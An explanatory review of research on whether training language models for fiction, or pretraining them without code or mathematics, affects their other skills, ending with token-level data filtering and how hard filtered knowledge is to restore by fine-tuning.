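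In Huan and colleagues' experiments, supervised training on mathematics reduced coding ability, while reinforcement learning on the same problems increased it by more than a third. How closely two skills appear to be linked therefore depends partly on the training method. If the same holds for fiction, fine-tuning a model on novels would be more likely to damage its mathematics than rewarding it for good stories would. But the experiments did not test fiction, and training on fiction may not affect other skills in the same way as training on mathematics.

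The analysis also suggests that some of the damage came from using habits of mathematical reasoning in other tasks. The researchers asked the models to write an email resigning from a job and checked which tokens the original model would have ranked differently. The email from the model trained with reinforcement learning contained 14 such tokens. The supervised model's response contained 158, including many like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which belong in a long mathematical solution. A model with this habit may do badly on a writing test while still being able to write a resignation email.

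Supervised fine-tuning often causes large losses in a model's general abilities. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025), it reduced a model's score on a hard general-knowledge test from 47.5% to 30.6%. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average loss of 33.2 percentage points on general abilities.

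### Whether the skill is gone or only hidden

In 2026, AI safety researchers investigated why training on another model's outputs often makes a model less capable. They used LoRA to train several student models on other models' responses to ordinary chat prompts. The students mostly kept their scores on MMLU and instruction following, but some became much worse at MATH-500 and olympiad problems. Removing the few mathematics problems from the chat data made no difference.

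Training on text without mathematics damaged mathematical ability and left other abilities mostly intact, which on its face is close to the desired result. Weak teachers do not fully explain the damage, because Qwen students also lost ability when they learned from stronger models. Unfamiliar data alone does not explain it either. Lists of numbers written by the teacher were harder for the students to predict than its chat responses, but training on the lists did much less damage.

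The researchers then tested whether the damage affected the whole model. They trained the student on an equal mix of its own responses and the teacher's, with a label in each prompt marking which kind to produce. The student then became worse at mathematics with the teacher's label (mode B) but not with its own (mode A). Changing the label cannot restore a skill that is missing from the weights, so the skill must have been suppressed rather than lost.

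The tentative explanation is that the students had adopted a style of reasoning they used badly. Qwen models, for example, normally write mathematics in a particular format, but stopped after learning from a small Llama model that rarely used it. Two further results support this explanation. Giving a student the opening words of one of its old solutions improved the rest of its answer, and training it briefly on its own earlier chat responses usually restored most of its mathematical performance. Those responses were not chosen to teach mathematics, so the student was probably recovering a habit rather than relearning a skill.

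Fiction would be an even less familiar style for solving equations. A model trained on novels might answer a word problem with a paragraph of narrative and skip the working, which lowers accuracy, as Cobbe and colleagues found when they first tested models on GSM8K. A poor mathematics score after fiction training would therefore be weak evidence that the skill had been removed. Researchers could check whether it remains by showing the model a few worked solutions in the prompt, or by training it briefly on its old responses.

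The loss was sometimes harder to reverse. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the Qwen students still recovered fully, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama model recovered only partly. Allowing a Qwen student up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem narrowed the gap with the original model but did not close it. Training on whole novels could take far longer than these runs on chat responses and might do more permanent damage.

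### Preventing the loss

Most researchers who study forgetting want to prevent it. An early attempt was self-distillation fine-tuning, a method from Yang and colleagues. Before training, the model rewrites each example answer in its own words. For mathematics, a program checks whether the rewritten solution still reaches the right answer, and keeps the original if it doesn't. The model then trains on the rewritten answers, which are closer to what it would have written on its own.

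With this method, the model learned the function-calling task slightly better than with ordinary fine-tuning. Its GSM8K score stayed at 29.1%, and its HumanEval score rose to 15.2%. Later work has refined the idea. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that examples written only by the initial model were not enough to prevent forgetting, but examples refreshed at every pass through the data reduced it substantially. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) limits how far the model can move from a reference point that also moves during training. With the method in *What Should SFT Learn?* (2026), a model trained on mathematics kept almost all its general ability, and its average accuracy fell from 56.1% to 55.9%.

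A model can therefore learn something new without losing much else, and training it to write better fiction need not make it worse at mathematics. Self-distillation suits fiction poorly, however, because a novel rewritten in the model's own words loses the prose that made it worth learning from, whereas a rewritten worked solution is still useful. The loss could be considerable, since *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that the training after pretraining makes a model's stories more uniform. Developers who want a model to write more like human authors have therefore trained it directly on human text, which should also cause more forgetting.

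### What happens after training on fiction

In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained several models on 2,000 short excerpts of fiction, repeating them 20 times until the models could predict them almost perfectly. This improved the models' writing, although such training normally ruins a model because it memorises the examples instead of learning anything general. Human judges compared the models' continuations of fiction, news and encyclopedia passages with the original human text. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, including two tests of whether it could recognise the sentiment of a sentence.

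| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations judged at least as good as the human text | 25.6% | 42.9% |
| Perplexity on the opening passages | 36 | 389 |
| MMLU, no examples in the prompt | 65.4% | 58.9% |
| Sentiment, no examples in the prompt | 84.7% | 39.3% |
| Sentiment, with examples in the prompt | 89.8% | 90.4% |

Much of the improvement came from reducing repetition. These figures come from models that always chose the most probable next token, which tends to make an ordinary model repeat itself. When the original model chose tokens with some randomness, as chatbots usually do, the judges rated its continuations as good as or better than the human text 38.5% of the time. The judges also saw only about 220 tokens of each continuation, far too few to assess a plot.

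Even so, the experiment is unusually useful because people judged the writing and the researchers also tested other abilities. Perplexity rose more than tenfold while the writing improved, which confirms that perplexity is a poor substitute for having people read the text. The sentiment results look like suppression, because the model did worse than guessing without examples to follow but as well as before with them. But on a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the model's score fell from 0.54 to 0.30 (where 1 is perfect) even with examples.

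The experiment did not test mathematics or coding separately. A DeepSeek model lost only about two points or less on MMLU, so the fall of about six points was not universal. The 2,000 excerpts contain only about half a million tokens of fiction, and a much larger training run could have a different effect.

Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, trained on far more text. They collected about 6,000 public-domain books from Project Gutenberg and used Qwen models to summarise each one by scene, then by chapter, and finally as a whole. They also generated a request that a user might have made for each book. They then trained the model in the reverse order, to start from the request and produce the plan for the book, then plans for its chapters, and finally the author's original text. Including the plans, the training set contained 649 million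 tokens, about 60% of them from the books themselves.

Zierstek and colleagues started with Ministral 3 14B Base, a general model made by pruning a 24-billion-parameter model and then distilling the larger model into the smaller one (*Ministral 3*, 2026). They chose it over a version trained as an assistant because assistants learn to be direct and truthful, while fiction needs liars, secrets and unreliable narrators. Following the approach of Carlsson and colleagues, they continued training until the model fitted the books very closely.

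They report that the resulting model writes better than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, two far larger general models. They compared the models on 360 requests for books, a third of them for fan fiction, and scored only the first chapters. A Gemma model extracted facts from each chapter, such as a character's goals or any unanswered questions, and they then applied fixed rules to those facts to determine whether the chapter passed each of seven tests.

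| Test | Fiction model (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) | Claude Opus 4.8 (%) | Best of three open-weight models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup becomes a live problem | 34.4 | 18.9 | 22.8 | 43.7 |
| Same goal stays active | 31.4 | 18.6 | 37.8 | 44.0 |
| Blocked goal triggers a response | 74.0 | 25.3 | 51.4 | 63.8 |
| Mystery remains unresolved | 32.3 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 15.9 |
| Initial situation is clear | 80.3 | 78.6 | 86.9 | 94.2 |
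| Viewpoint control holds | 88.5 | 86.9 | 91.7 | 93.1 |
| Exposition meets a local need | 15.8 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 14.2 |

The fiction model beat GPT-5.5 on all seven tests and Claude on four. But at least one of the open-weight general models did better on four of the seven, and the fiction model averaged 51% across the tests, compared with 49% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. That is impressive for a 14-billion-parameter model, but much less decisive than the headline comparison suggests.

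The tests are also a narrow measure of good writing. They would pass a clumsy chapter that leaves a question open and gives its hero an obstacle, and might fail a beautiful but slow opening. No human readers took part in the comparison. The researchers designed the tests themselves and have a commercial interest in the result, since they all work at Pageshift Entertainment, the company that built the model. The comparison leaves out the original Ministral model, so it can't show how much the training improved its fiction. In longer works, later chapters followed their plans less closely, and very long outputs eventually got stuck in repetition.

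After the training on books, the model still solved roughly half the problems in GSM8K when Zierstek and colleagues gave it an instruction-style prompt. They had not expected this from a model trained only on plans and novels. They suspect the original model had seen instruction-like data before its release. They do not mention a coding test alongside this result, and no one appears to have published a coding score for a model after training it on fiction.

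There is no GSM8K score for the model before it was trained on fiction, so the size of any loss is uncertain. *Ministral 3* reports that the original model scored 67.6% on MATH and 71.6% on MBPP. A model that can solve two-thirds of the competition problems in MATH should solve well over half of the grade-school problems in GSM8K, so the training probably reduced its mathematics score. Some of that reduction could be due to style, as in the experiments with chat responses, and a prompt with worked examples might recover it.

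But a model that solves half of GSM8K is far from having lost mathematics. After training on hundreds of millions of tokens of novels and plans, repeated until it fitted them closely, the model could still do multi-step arithmetic without any retraining. Zierstek and colleagues want less of this residual behaviour because they think the instruction-like data behind it also makes the model insert real historical figures into stories where they don't belong. They plan to start from an older base model with less of it, or to pretrain a new one on more carefully chosen text.

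## Experiments that leave code or mathematics out of pretraining: the effect on other skills

A developer could train a fiction model from scratch without code or mathematics, so that there would be no such skills to remove later, but its writing might suffer. In the experiments so far, leaving out code or mathematics usually changed average scores on general language tests by less than a tenth, and researchers disagree about whether the change is a loss or a gain. None of the experiments tested fiction separately.

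Code and mathematics make up a fairly small part of many open pretraining mixtures. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) lists 12% code and 3% mathematics for the first training stage of SmolLM3, 7.1% and 3.4% for OLMo3, and 6.1% and 1.3% for Marin. Removing both would free 7% to 15% of the training budget for other text.

### Models trained with and without code

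The best-known evidence that code helps comes from *To Code, or Not to Code?* (2025), in which Aryabumi, Su and colleagues pretrained 64 models with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. Their text-only model trained on 400 billion tokens of web pages, books, encyclopedia articles and scientific papers. Another model also trained on 400 billion tokens, but 30% of them were code. The first 200 billion were half text and half code, and the remaining 200 billion were 10% code.

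The table gives scores for the 470-million-parameter versions. Language reasoning is the average of 11 tests, including one in which the model picks the right ending for a very short story. World knowledge is the average of two trivia tests, and coding is the average of HumanEval and MBPP.

| Model | Language reasoning (%) | World knowledge (%) | Coding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 49.0 | 9.5 | 0.4 |
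| Text and code | 53.0 | 9.9 | 4.8 |
| Text only, after cooldown | 54.1 | 11.1 | 4.4 |
| Text and code, after cooldown | 54.9 | 10.9 | 5.8 |

Before the cooldown, the model with code scored 8.2% higher on reasoning and 4.2% higher on knowledge in relative terms, though the gain in knowledge was only 0.4 percentage points.

The cooldown was a final phase of training on 40 billion tokens of high-quality text, mathematics, instructions and code. It nearly closed the gap in reasoning and slightly reversed the gap in knowledge. But a fifth of the cooldown data was code, so the text-only model had now been trained on some code. Most of the benefit may have come from this small amount of code late in training, or from the better text. When Aryabumi and colleagues left code out of the cooldown for the other model, its reasoning did not improve at all, which suggests that the code mattered.

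In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained six models from random weights on 200 billion tokens each, with code making up between 0% and 100% of the data. Compared with no code, 25% code raised reasoning scores by 3.4% and lowered knowledge scores by 3.4%. At 75% code, reasoning was still about as good as with none, but knowledge scores were 31% lower. The larger gain of 8.2% came from a recipe that also changed the order of the data, which may account for some of it.

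Aryabumi and colleagues also had the language model Command-R+ compare the models' answers to 200 open-ended prompts unrelated to code. Two models trained with code beat the text-only model, with win rates 6.6 percentage points above their loss rates. Of the pretraining results, this is the closest to a test of writing. But the researchers instructed Command-R+ to look for correct reasoning, factual accuracy, fluent grammar and answers that did what the prompt asked. The instructions did not mention originality, character or plot, and factual accuracy is not usually a standard for judging stories.

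The sample was also small. If a model wins a share w of n comparisons and loses a share l, the standard error of the difference is

√((w + l − (w − l)²) / n)

After the cooldown, the best recipe won 37.7% of its comparisons with the text-only model and lost 33.7%. The standard error with 200 prompts is about 6 points, which is larger than this 4-point lead. The 6.6-point lead is probably not much larger than its standard error. Code may have improved the models' open-ended writing, but 200 prompts are too few to show it.

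The experiments show little about mathematics, because even the best of the 470-million-parameter models solved only 4.1% of GSM8K problems. The text-only data also included scientific papers, so it still contained some mathematics.

### Adding code without taking text away

In those experiments, every token of code took the place of a token of text. A model with code could therefore do worse at a language task because code is harmful or because it has read less. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, used two designs to separate these explanations. In the fixed-total design, every model trained on 132 billion tokens, and code replaced up to 90% of the text. In the added-code design, every model saw 132 billion tokens of text, and the total grew with the share of code m:

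total tokens = text tokens / (1 − m)

The total was 264 billion tokens at 50% code. The researchers also trained text-only models on the larger totals as controls. All the models had about 374 million parameters, with five random seeds for each mixture.

Code helped with tasks that have a formal answer. In one, the model converts a sentence such as "The fox stole the cheese" into a notation like steal(agent = fox, theme = cheese). On the hardest examples in a simplified version of this task, the best-fit line rises by 15 percentage points between no code and all code in the fixed-total design, and by 17 points in the added-code design. Code did not generally make the models better at closing brackets, so that skill alone does not explain the gain.

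Code also helped with multiple-choice arithmetic, especially with longer numbers. In the fixed-total design, arithmetic performance was best at 40–50% code and tended to decline above that. The benefit from code fits the evidence that trained models use some of the same neurons for arithmetic in symbols, word problems and Python.

Models trained with code also did worse on other language tasks, including one that required turning active sentences into passive ones. On that task, the best-fit line for accuracy fell by 42 points when code replaced text within a fixed total, and by 26 points when code was added without removing text. Text-only controls did better than the models with code, so code did harm even when it displaced no text. The controls' accuracy also fell as they were trained on more text, though less steeply, so code caused only part of the 26-point decline.

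Including code in pretraining also lowered scores on general knowledge, interpreting indirect answers, and reasoning about fantasy situations, such as whether the devil still controls a soul that the postal service lost before delivering it to him. These are small multiple-choice tests, but they are closer than arithmetic to what a reader of fiction does. On this evidence, a fiction model might benefit slightly from pretraining without code.

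Across all the tasks, code made the results more varied and improved the top quarter of them, but the change in the average was not statistically significant. Petty and colleagues nevertheless conclude that code is helpful on balance. That is reasonable for a general assistant, but a fiction model needs some of the tested skills much more than others.

An earlier study, *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2023), reached a more favourable conclusion about code but had weaker controls. It compared a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on 100 gigabytes of text with one trained on a similar collection plus 50 gigabytes of Python. The model with Python did better on all six tests, including legal and scientific questions. But it also used a different vocabulary and, by Petty and colleagues' count, had about 42 billion tokens of training data rather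 than 26.5 billion, and more data of almost any kind might have helped.

Some of the gains were also small. The logical reasoning score rose from 36.4% to 40.9%. These figures match 8 and 9 correct answers out of 22, so the model may have answered only one more question correctly.

### Removing code and mathematics separately

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, removed code from the pretraining data of one set of models and mathematics from that of another. They sorted a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens into seven domains: web text, pure code, mixed code and language, mathematics, Wikipedia, books and multilingual text. Pure code meant programs without their comments or explanations. The mixed domain, which stayed in every version of the corpus, contained material such as notebooks and question-and-answer pages, where code appears among explanations.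 When the researchers removed pure code or mathematics, they increased the other domains in proportion to keep the total the same.

The models trained on only part of the 10-trillion-token corpus, an estimated 200 billion tokens, or 2%. The paper gives 24,000 training steps with 2,048 sequences each, and the estimate assumes a typical length of 4,096 tokens per sequence.

In the main comparison, the model whose training data included pure code scored on average 14.38% lower on mathematics than the model without it. The difference was 22.64% on MATH but close to zero on GSM8K. The model with code also scored 2.39% lower on HellaSwag and 2.11% lower on PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects. All these percentages are relative, and some of the largest come from tests on which small models usually score poorly.

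Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models. These are some of their results for a conventional model with 5 billion parameters:

| Test | All data (%) | No pure code (%) | No mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding) | 48.8 | 25.0 | 49.4 |
| Stricter MBPP (coding) | 45.5 | 22.8 | 45.8 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 64.6 | 63.1 | 44.3 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 38.0 | 45.4 | 11.6 |
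| MMLU (general knowledge) | 52.0 | 53.8 | 52.3 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 61.6 | 62.8 | 63.0 |

When Zhao and colleagues removed pure code from the pretraining data, coding scores fell by half, with little harm to mathematics. Removing mathematics left coding intact. General knowledge and common sense improved slightly in both cases. These results are encouraging for a developer who wants to leave out both code and mathematics, but the study did not remove both from the same model.

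But neither skill disappeared. The model without pure code still solved a quarter of the HumanEval problems, probably because it had read code in the mixed domain and on the web. The model without the mathematics domain still solved 44% of GSM8K. Removing a skill entirely would require finding examples of it throughout the corpus, including in ordinary web pages. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes a similar problem after most of pretraining. Removing three code sources that made up 24.8% of the data did not lower coding accuracy after the model was then trained on mathematics. In one setting, accuracy rose from 16.5% to 18.7%. The remaining data could still have contained code.

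Some detailed results differ between the main comparison and the four follow-up models. In the main comparison, pure code lowered the score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, by 47%, but all four follow-up models did better on that test when trained with code. Mathematical data lowered the score on CruxEval, a test of predicting what a program does, by 17% in the main comparison, but all four follow-up models did better on it with mathematics than without. The broad pattern is more reliable. Each domain mattered most for its own skill, and leaving either one out slightly improved HellaSwag scores in both of the conventional models. Claims about how code affects a particular mathematics test, or how mathematics affects a particular coding test, need more evidence.

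Zhao and colleagues also tested whether mathematical text helps more when it is laid out like code. They trained a simple classifier to tell code from ordinary text and used it to select mathematical samples with clear steps and indentation. Replacing part of the mathematical data with these samples, without increasing the total, raised mathematics scores by 17.56% on average, but GSM8K scores fell by 6.29% and coding scores by only about 1%. The researchers conclude that structured reasoning helps with hard mathematics and that executable code does not. However, the selected samples were about five times as long as the originals and contained more steps, so the layout may not explain the gain.

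### Where the models process code and mathematics

Most of Zhao and colleagues' models used a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many small subnetworks called experts. A router selects a few experts for each token and combines their outputs. If the experts specialized during training, the router's selections roughly show which skills share parts of the network.

The researchers recorded these choices while the models answered mathematics problems, wrote code and answered general questions. They compared each model with the one trained on all the data, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

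JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P || M) + ½ KL(Q || M)

P and Q are the shares of tokens that the two models send to each expert, and M is the average of P and Q. The divergence is zero when the two models use their experts in the same proportions.

The model trained without pure code used its experts very differently on coding tasks. On mathematics, expert use changed substantially in the model trained without mathematical data and somewhat in the one trained without pure code. This suggests that code and mathematics share some experts, which would make it easier to remove both together.

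The comparison assumes that an expert in one model corresponds to the expert with the same number in another, but separately trained networks could use differently numbered experts for the same job. However, removing the structured mathematical samples changed the routing only a little, so the numbering seems to have stayed roughly aligned. The analysis did not include routing for stories, so it cannot show how much fiction shares with either skill.

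### Why the studies disagree

Experiments disagree partly because they differ in what replaces the code. Suppose a developer normally trains a model on 70 billion tokens of ordinary text, 20 billion of code and 10 billion of mathematics, and the model scores 50 on a mathematics test. Suppose also that doubling the mathematical text adds 12 points, including the code adds 2, and ordinary text makes no difference. Replacing the code with ordinary text would then lower the score to 48, while replacing it with equal amounts of mathematics and ordinary text would raise the score to 60.

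| Training data | Text (billions) | Code (billions) | Mathematics (billions) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 70 | 20 | 10 | 50.0 |
| No code, space left empty | 70 | 0 | 10 | 48.0 |
| No code, space filled with ordinary text | 90 | 0 | 10 | 48.0 |
| No code, space filled in proportion | 87.5 | 0 | 12.5 | 51.9 |

In the last row, the model loses the 2 points that code contributed but gains 12 × log₂(12.5/10), or 3.9 points, from the extra mathematics, so removing code appears to help even though code is useful in this example.

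Zhao and colleagues replaced the code they removed by scaling up the rest of the data in proportion, so their model without code also trained on more mathematical text. They note that code typically makes up 10–30% of a pretraining corpus. Replacing that much in this way would increase the mathematical text by 11–43%. Their result therefore shows that code is less useful for mathematics than an equal amount of the other data, which includes mathematics, and they describe it as a fixed-budget trade-off. It does not show that code makes a model worse at mathematics when the amount of mathematical text stays the same.

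Leaving out code does benefit a fiction model by making room for more novels, as long as there are enough good ones. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) examined the opposite case, adding ordinary text to the training data of coding models. The extra text helped when code was scarce for the size of the model and hurt when code was plentiful. If fiction follows the same pattern, a developer with few novels would need other kinds of text, while one with a very large collection could train mostly on fiction.

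The researchers also define code differently. Aryabumi and colleagues include markup such as Markdown and web pages, which can contain much ordinary prose. When they replaced 15% of a code-only training set with software discussions, question-and-answer pages and notebooks, language reasoning improved by 6.3%. Replacing 20% with markup improved it by 2.8%. Both results support Zhao and colleagues' view that explanations around code help more than the code itself. But Aryabumi and colleagues got the largest gain, 9%, by replacing 10% with synthetic Python problems whose solutions had passed formal checks. This gain is harder to reconcile with the claim that pure code does not help reasoning, unless the problems also contained useful written explanations.

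A model trained without code may also look better or worse at mathematics depending on whether the test lets it write programs. *MegaMath* (2025) compared mathematical training data containing different amounts of code, in short runs of 5 billion tokens. When code made up a third of the mixture, the average score for answers worked out in words fell from 19.0 to 16.4, but the score when the model could write a program to compute the answer rose from 15.6 to 17.5.

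Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, looked for more general patterns in 52 open models with known training mixtures. They began with a standard formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

loss = L₀ + A / N^α + B / D^β

L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results. The researchers let β depend on the kinds of text in the mixture. For HumanEval, β was 0.45 with the full mixture and 0.18 without code, so doubling the data would shrink the last term by 27% with code and by 12% without it. Even models trained without dedicated code data therefore get better at predicting correct programs as their training data grows, which makes it harder to leave coding out of a large model.

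Books and encyclopedias had a negative effect on coding test scores, which fits the idea that prose and code compete for a limited budget. But mathematical data had a larger estimated effect on HumanEval than code did (1.34 against 0.47), which is hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model trained without mathematics codes just as well. Mixtures with more code may also tend to have more mathematics, so the estimate for mathematics may include some of the effect of code. Hamidieh and colleagues caution that their estimates are associations, which do not establish causes by themselves.

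### Which properties of code matter

If code does help with language, a developer might be able to get the same benefit from something that doesn't teach programming. Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, altered code in many ways to find out which of its properties matter. They fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 120,000 programming tasks and their solutions, then repeated the training with altered solutions, for a total of 3,331 runs. A short piece of Python shows some of the changes:

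| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | if age > 18: print("adult") |
| Spaces removed | ifage>18:print("adult") |
| Names replaced | if var_1 > 18: print("adult") |
| Keywords replaced with nonsense | foo age > 18: print("adult") |
| Rewritten as pseudocode | IF age is over 18 THEN output "adult" |
| Rewritten as steps in English | Check whether the age is over 18. If it is, print "adult". |

Changing the code's structure, such as by removing spaces, generally did more harm than changing names, keywords or comments, especially on mathematics and coding tests. But some structural changes did little harm. Outside code generation, pseudocode and flowcharts often worked as well as real code or better, while plain English steps generally worked worst. Code with nonsensical or misleading comments was still surprisingly useful. The programming language made a small difference. Python was often best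 for language tasks, and languages such as Java and Rust were often best for mathematics.

Models therefore seem to benefit from a regular layout that makes the order of steps clear, whether or not a computer could run the result. This is broadly consistent with Zhao and colleagues' experiment on structured mathematics. The evidence that code helps with language at all is weaker. Waheed and colleagues compared each model without fine-tuning to versions fine-tuned on text, on code and on both. One of the two versions fine-tuned with code came first on 64% of language tasks, compared with the roughly 50% expected if all four versions were equally good. The models had already seen code in pretraining, so these experiments cannot show what a model that had never seen code would lack.

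The kind of program also matters. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How code helps different tasks?*, fine-tuned six models on ten categories of Python, such as string handling and sorting. A mixture of all ten raised every model's average question-answering score, by 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points. It raised some mathematics and coding scores and lowered others, and the best category depended on the model and the task. The researchers compared the fine-tuned models with the originals, not with models fine-tuned on ordinary text, so the gains may partly reflect extra practice at following instructions.

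Exercises that are neither code nor ordinary language can also help. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), small models trained briefly on abstract tasks, such as operations on sets, before learning from Wikipedia articles or Java programs. This lowered their perplexity on both kinds of text. A developer might therefore use such exercises instead of code to give a fiction model whatever general benefit structured data provides. But the exercises also made Java easier to learn, so they might make it easier for someone to teach the finished model to program.

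### Skills closer to fiction

A writer needs to understand people's motives, and some evidence suggests that code affects this skill differently from other kinds of common sense. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared nine pretraining mixtures containing 25%, 35% or 45% code. In models with 1 billion parameters, more code correlated strongly with lower scores on the common-sense tests HellaSwag (−0.94) and PIQA (−0.77), in line with Zhao and colleagues' results. Scores on Social IQa, which tests reasoning about people's motives and reactions, tended to rise with more code (0.51).

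If that last result held up, removing code might make a model slightly worse at writing believable characters. But with only nine mixtures, a correlation needs to be about 0.67 or stronger to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Also, none of the models compared was trained without code.

Researchers have mostly optimised pretraining mixtures for purposes other than creative writing. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) notes that earlier work on mixing data considered topic, quality and format but not narrative structure. A mixture chosen for its MMLU score could therefore contain too few stories, or too few good ones.

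*DataDecide* (2025) released small models trained on Dolma 1.7, a public corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens, along with versions trained without its code or without both its code and mathematics. Readers could compare stories by these models directly, without anyone pretraining a new one. The stories would be crude because the models are small, and a difference in how well the models keep track of two characters in a room might not carry over to a model that can write a novel.

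## Filtered and historical training text: whether the missing skill stays missing

When Zhao and colleagues left the code or mathematics collection out of pretraining, their models could still solve some of the problems, because programs and sums also appear in ordinary web pages. Developers can withhold a skill more thoroughly by filtering individual words, using only old text, or generating a whole corpus for the purpose. With these methods, code seems fairly easy to keep out of a model, but arithmetic is much harder because it appears throughout ordinary prose.

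### Filtering words instead of documents

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tried to keep language models from learning medicine without harming their knowledge of biology. Medicine was a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, chosen because even fairly small models learn enough of it to measure. The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

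Document filtering, the usual approach, discards every page that a classifier judges to be medical. The classifier flagged 18% of pages, but only half the tokens on those pages were medical, so filtering discarded about as much harmless text as medical text. It also left stray medical phrases in many of the pages it kept, because only about 23% of all pages contained no medical tokens.

Token filtering judges each token separately. Training minimises

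loss = −Σ_t m_t · log p(x_t | earlier tokens)

where x_t is the token at position t, and m_t is 0 for medical tokens and 1 for all others. In the version called loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but never trains to predict them. In token removal, a placeholder also replaces them, so the model doesn't see them either.

Suppose a developer used these methods to filter out arithmetic, and a novel contained the sentence "He owed three men nine pounds each, twenty-seven in all, and fled." A token filter might flag everything from "nine" to "all".

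| Method | What the model reads | What it trains to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering, novel kept | the whole sentence | the whole sentence, including the sum |
| Document filtering, novel discarded | nothing | nothing |
| Loss masking | the whole sentence | "He owed three men" and "and fled" |
| Token removal | the sentence with blanks for the sum | "He owed three men" and "and fled" |

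If a novel contains a sum, document filtering must either remove the whole novel or leave the sum in the training data. Token filtering can remove just the sum. Rathi and Radford compared the two methods in models with 521 million parameters, using filters that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When both methods reduced performance in medicine by the same amount, token filtering reduced performance in biology less.

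Labelling the tokens is the hard part. Rathi and Radford used a Gemma model and a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits the model's internal activity into features that people can describe in words. They found 600 features with medical descriptions. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a token already labelled as medical. The second rule covers phrases like "insert the catheter", in which only one word is obviously medical. They then trained a much smaller classifier to imitate these labels. Running it over the whole corpus took a small fraction of the compute used for pretraining.

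Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences were only slightly worse. A developer could therefore ask a language model which sentences contain mathematics and use the answers to train a token filter.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford measured the effect as a compute slowdown. They took the loss of a filtered model on medical text and estimated how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss:

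slowdown = compute used by the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

For the largest models, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. On the same computers, an unfiltered model would take about 86 seconds to match the medical loss that a model trained with token removal reached in a week, and about 5.6 hours to match that of a model trained for a week with document filtering.

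A 7,000-fold difference in compute corresponds to only about an 84-fold difference in model size. The models trained on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, so doubling the parameter count also doubled the training text and quadrupled the compute. Compute therefore grew with the square of the parameter count.

| Filtering of the 1.8-billion-parameter model | Slowdown | Unfiltered model with about the same medical loss | Text read by that unfiltered model |
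|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.8 billion parameters | 36 billion tokens |
| Document filtering | 30 | 330 million parameters | 6.6 billion tokens |
| Token removal | 7,000 | 22 million parameters | 0.43 billion tokens |

The figure of 7,000 probably depends on extending the trend beyond the models Rathi and Radford trained, because a model with 22 million parameters is smaller than any in the main series. The figure is better read as "several thousand" than as a precise measurement.

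The slowdown also increased with model size. Filtered models got better at predicting medical text as they grew, but more slowly than unfiltered ones. This is encouraging for building a large fiction model that lacks mathematics, since a little mathematics left in the training data need not make the model fully competent. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend might reverse in much larger models, which could learn a lot from the few samples the filter misses.

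Loss is a slightly unfair measure here because the filter directly prevents the model from being trained to predict medical words. The researchers therefore also trained the largest models to answer questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores in other sciences and the humanities did not noticeably decline, except that token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine.

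A Claude model graded the models' free-form answers to common health questions. Token filtering made the answers about 10 to 20 times less likely to be correct, and three to four times less relevant and coherent. One answer began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria" and then repeated the word "bacteria" over and over. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions from which the researchers had removed the medical questions, performance fell very slightly.

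That contrast is close to what someone building a fiction-writing model would want, but Rathi and Radford did not test stories, and a story cannot always avoid the missing subject. A model that knows no medicine might describe a sea voyage well, then write nonsense when the ship's surgeon appears. One that can't do arithmetic would have the same problem whenever a character counted money or worked out someone's age.

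### How hard the skill is to put back

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical articles until they matched the unfiltered model's medical loss. For comparison, they also applied RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity on unwanted text, to unfiltered models. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-removal model needed 13 times as many tokens to recover as the RMU model, the loss-masking model three times as many, and the document-filtering model only 1.5 times as many.

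The RMU model started with by far the worst medical loss, but its loss fell almost at once, as would be expected if the knowledge had only been suppressed. Models filtered by token removal needed over four times as much retraining as those filtered by loss masking, so a model apparently learns something useful from words it reads but is never trained to predict.

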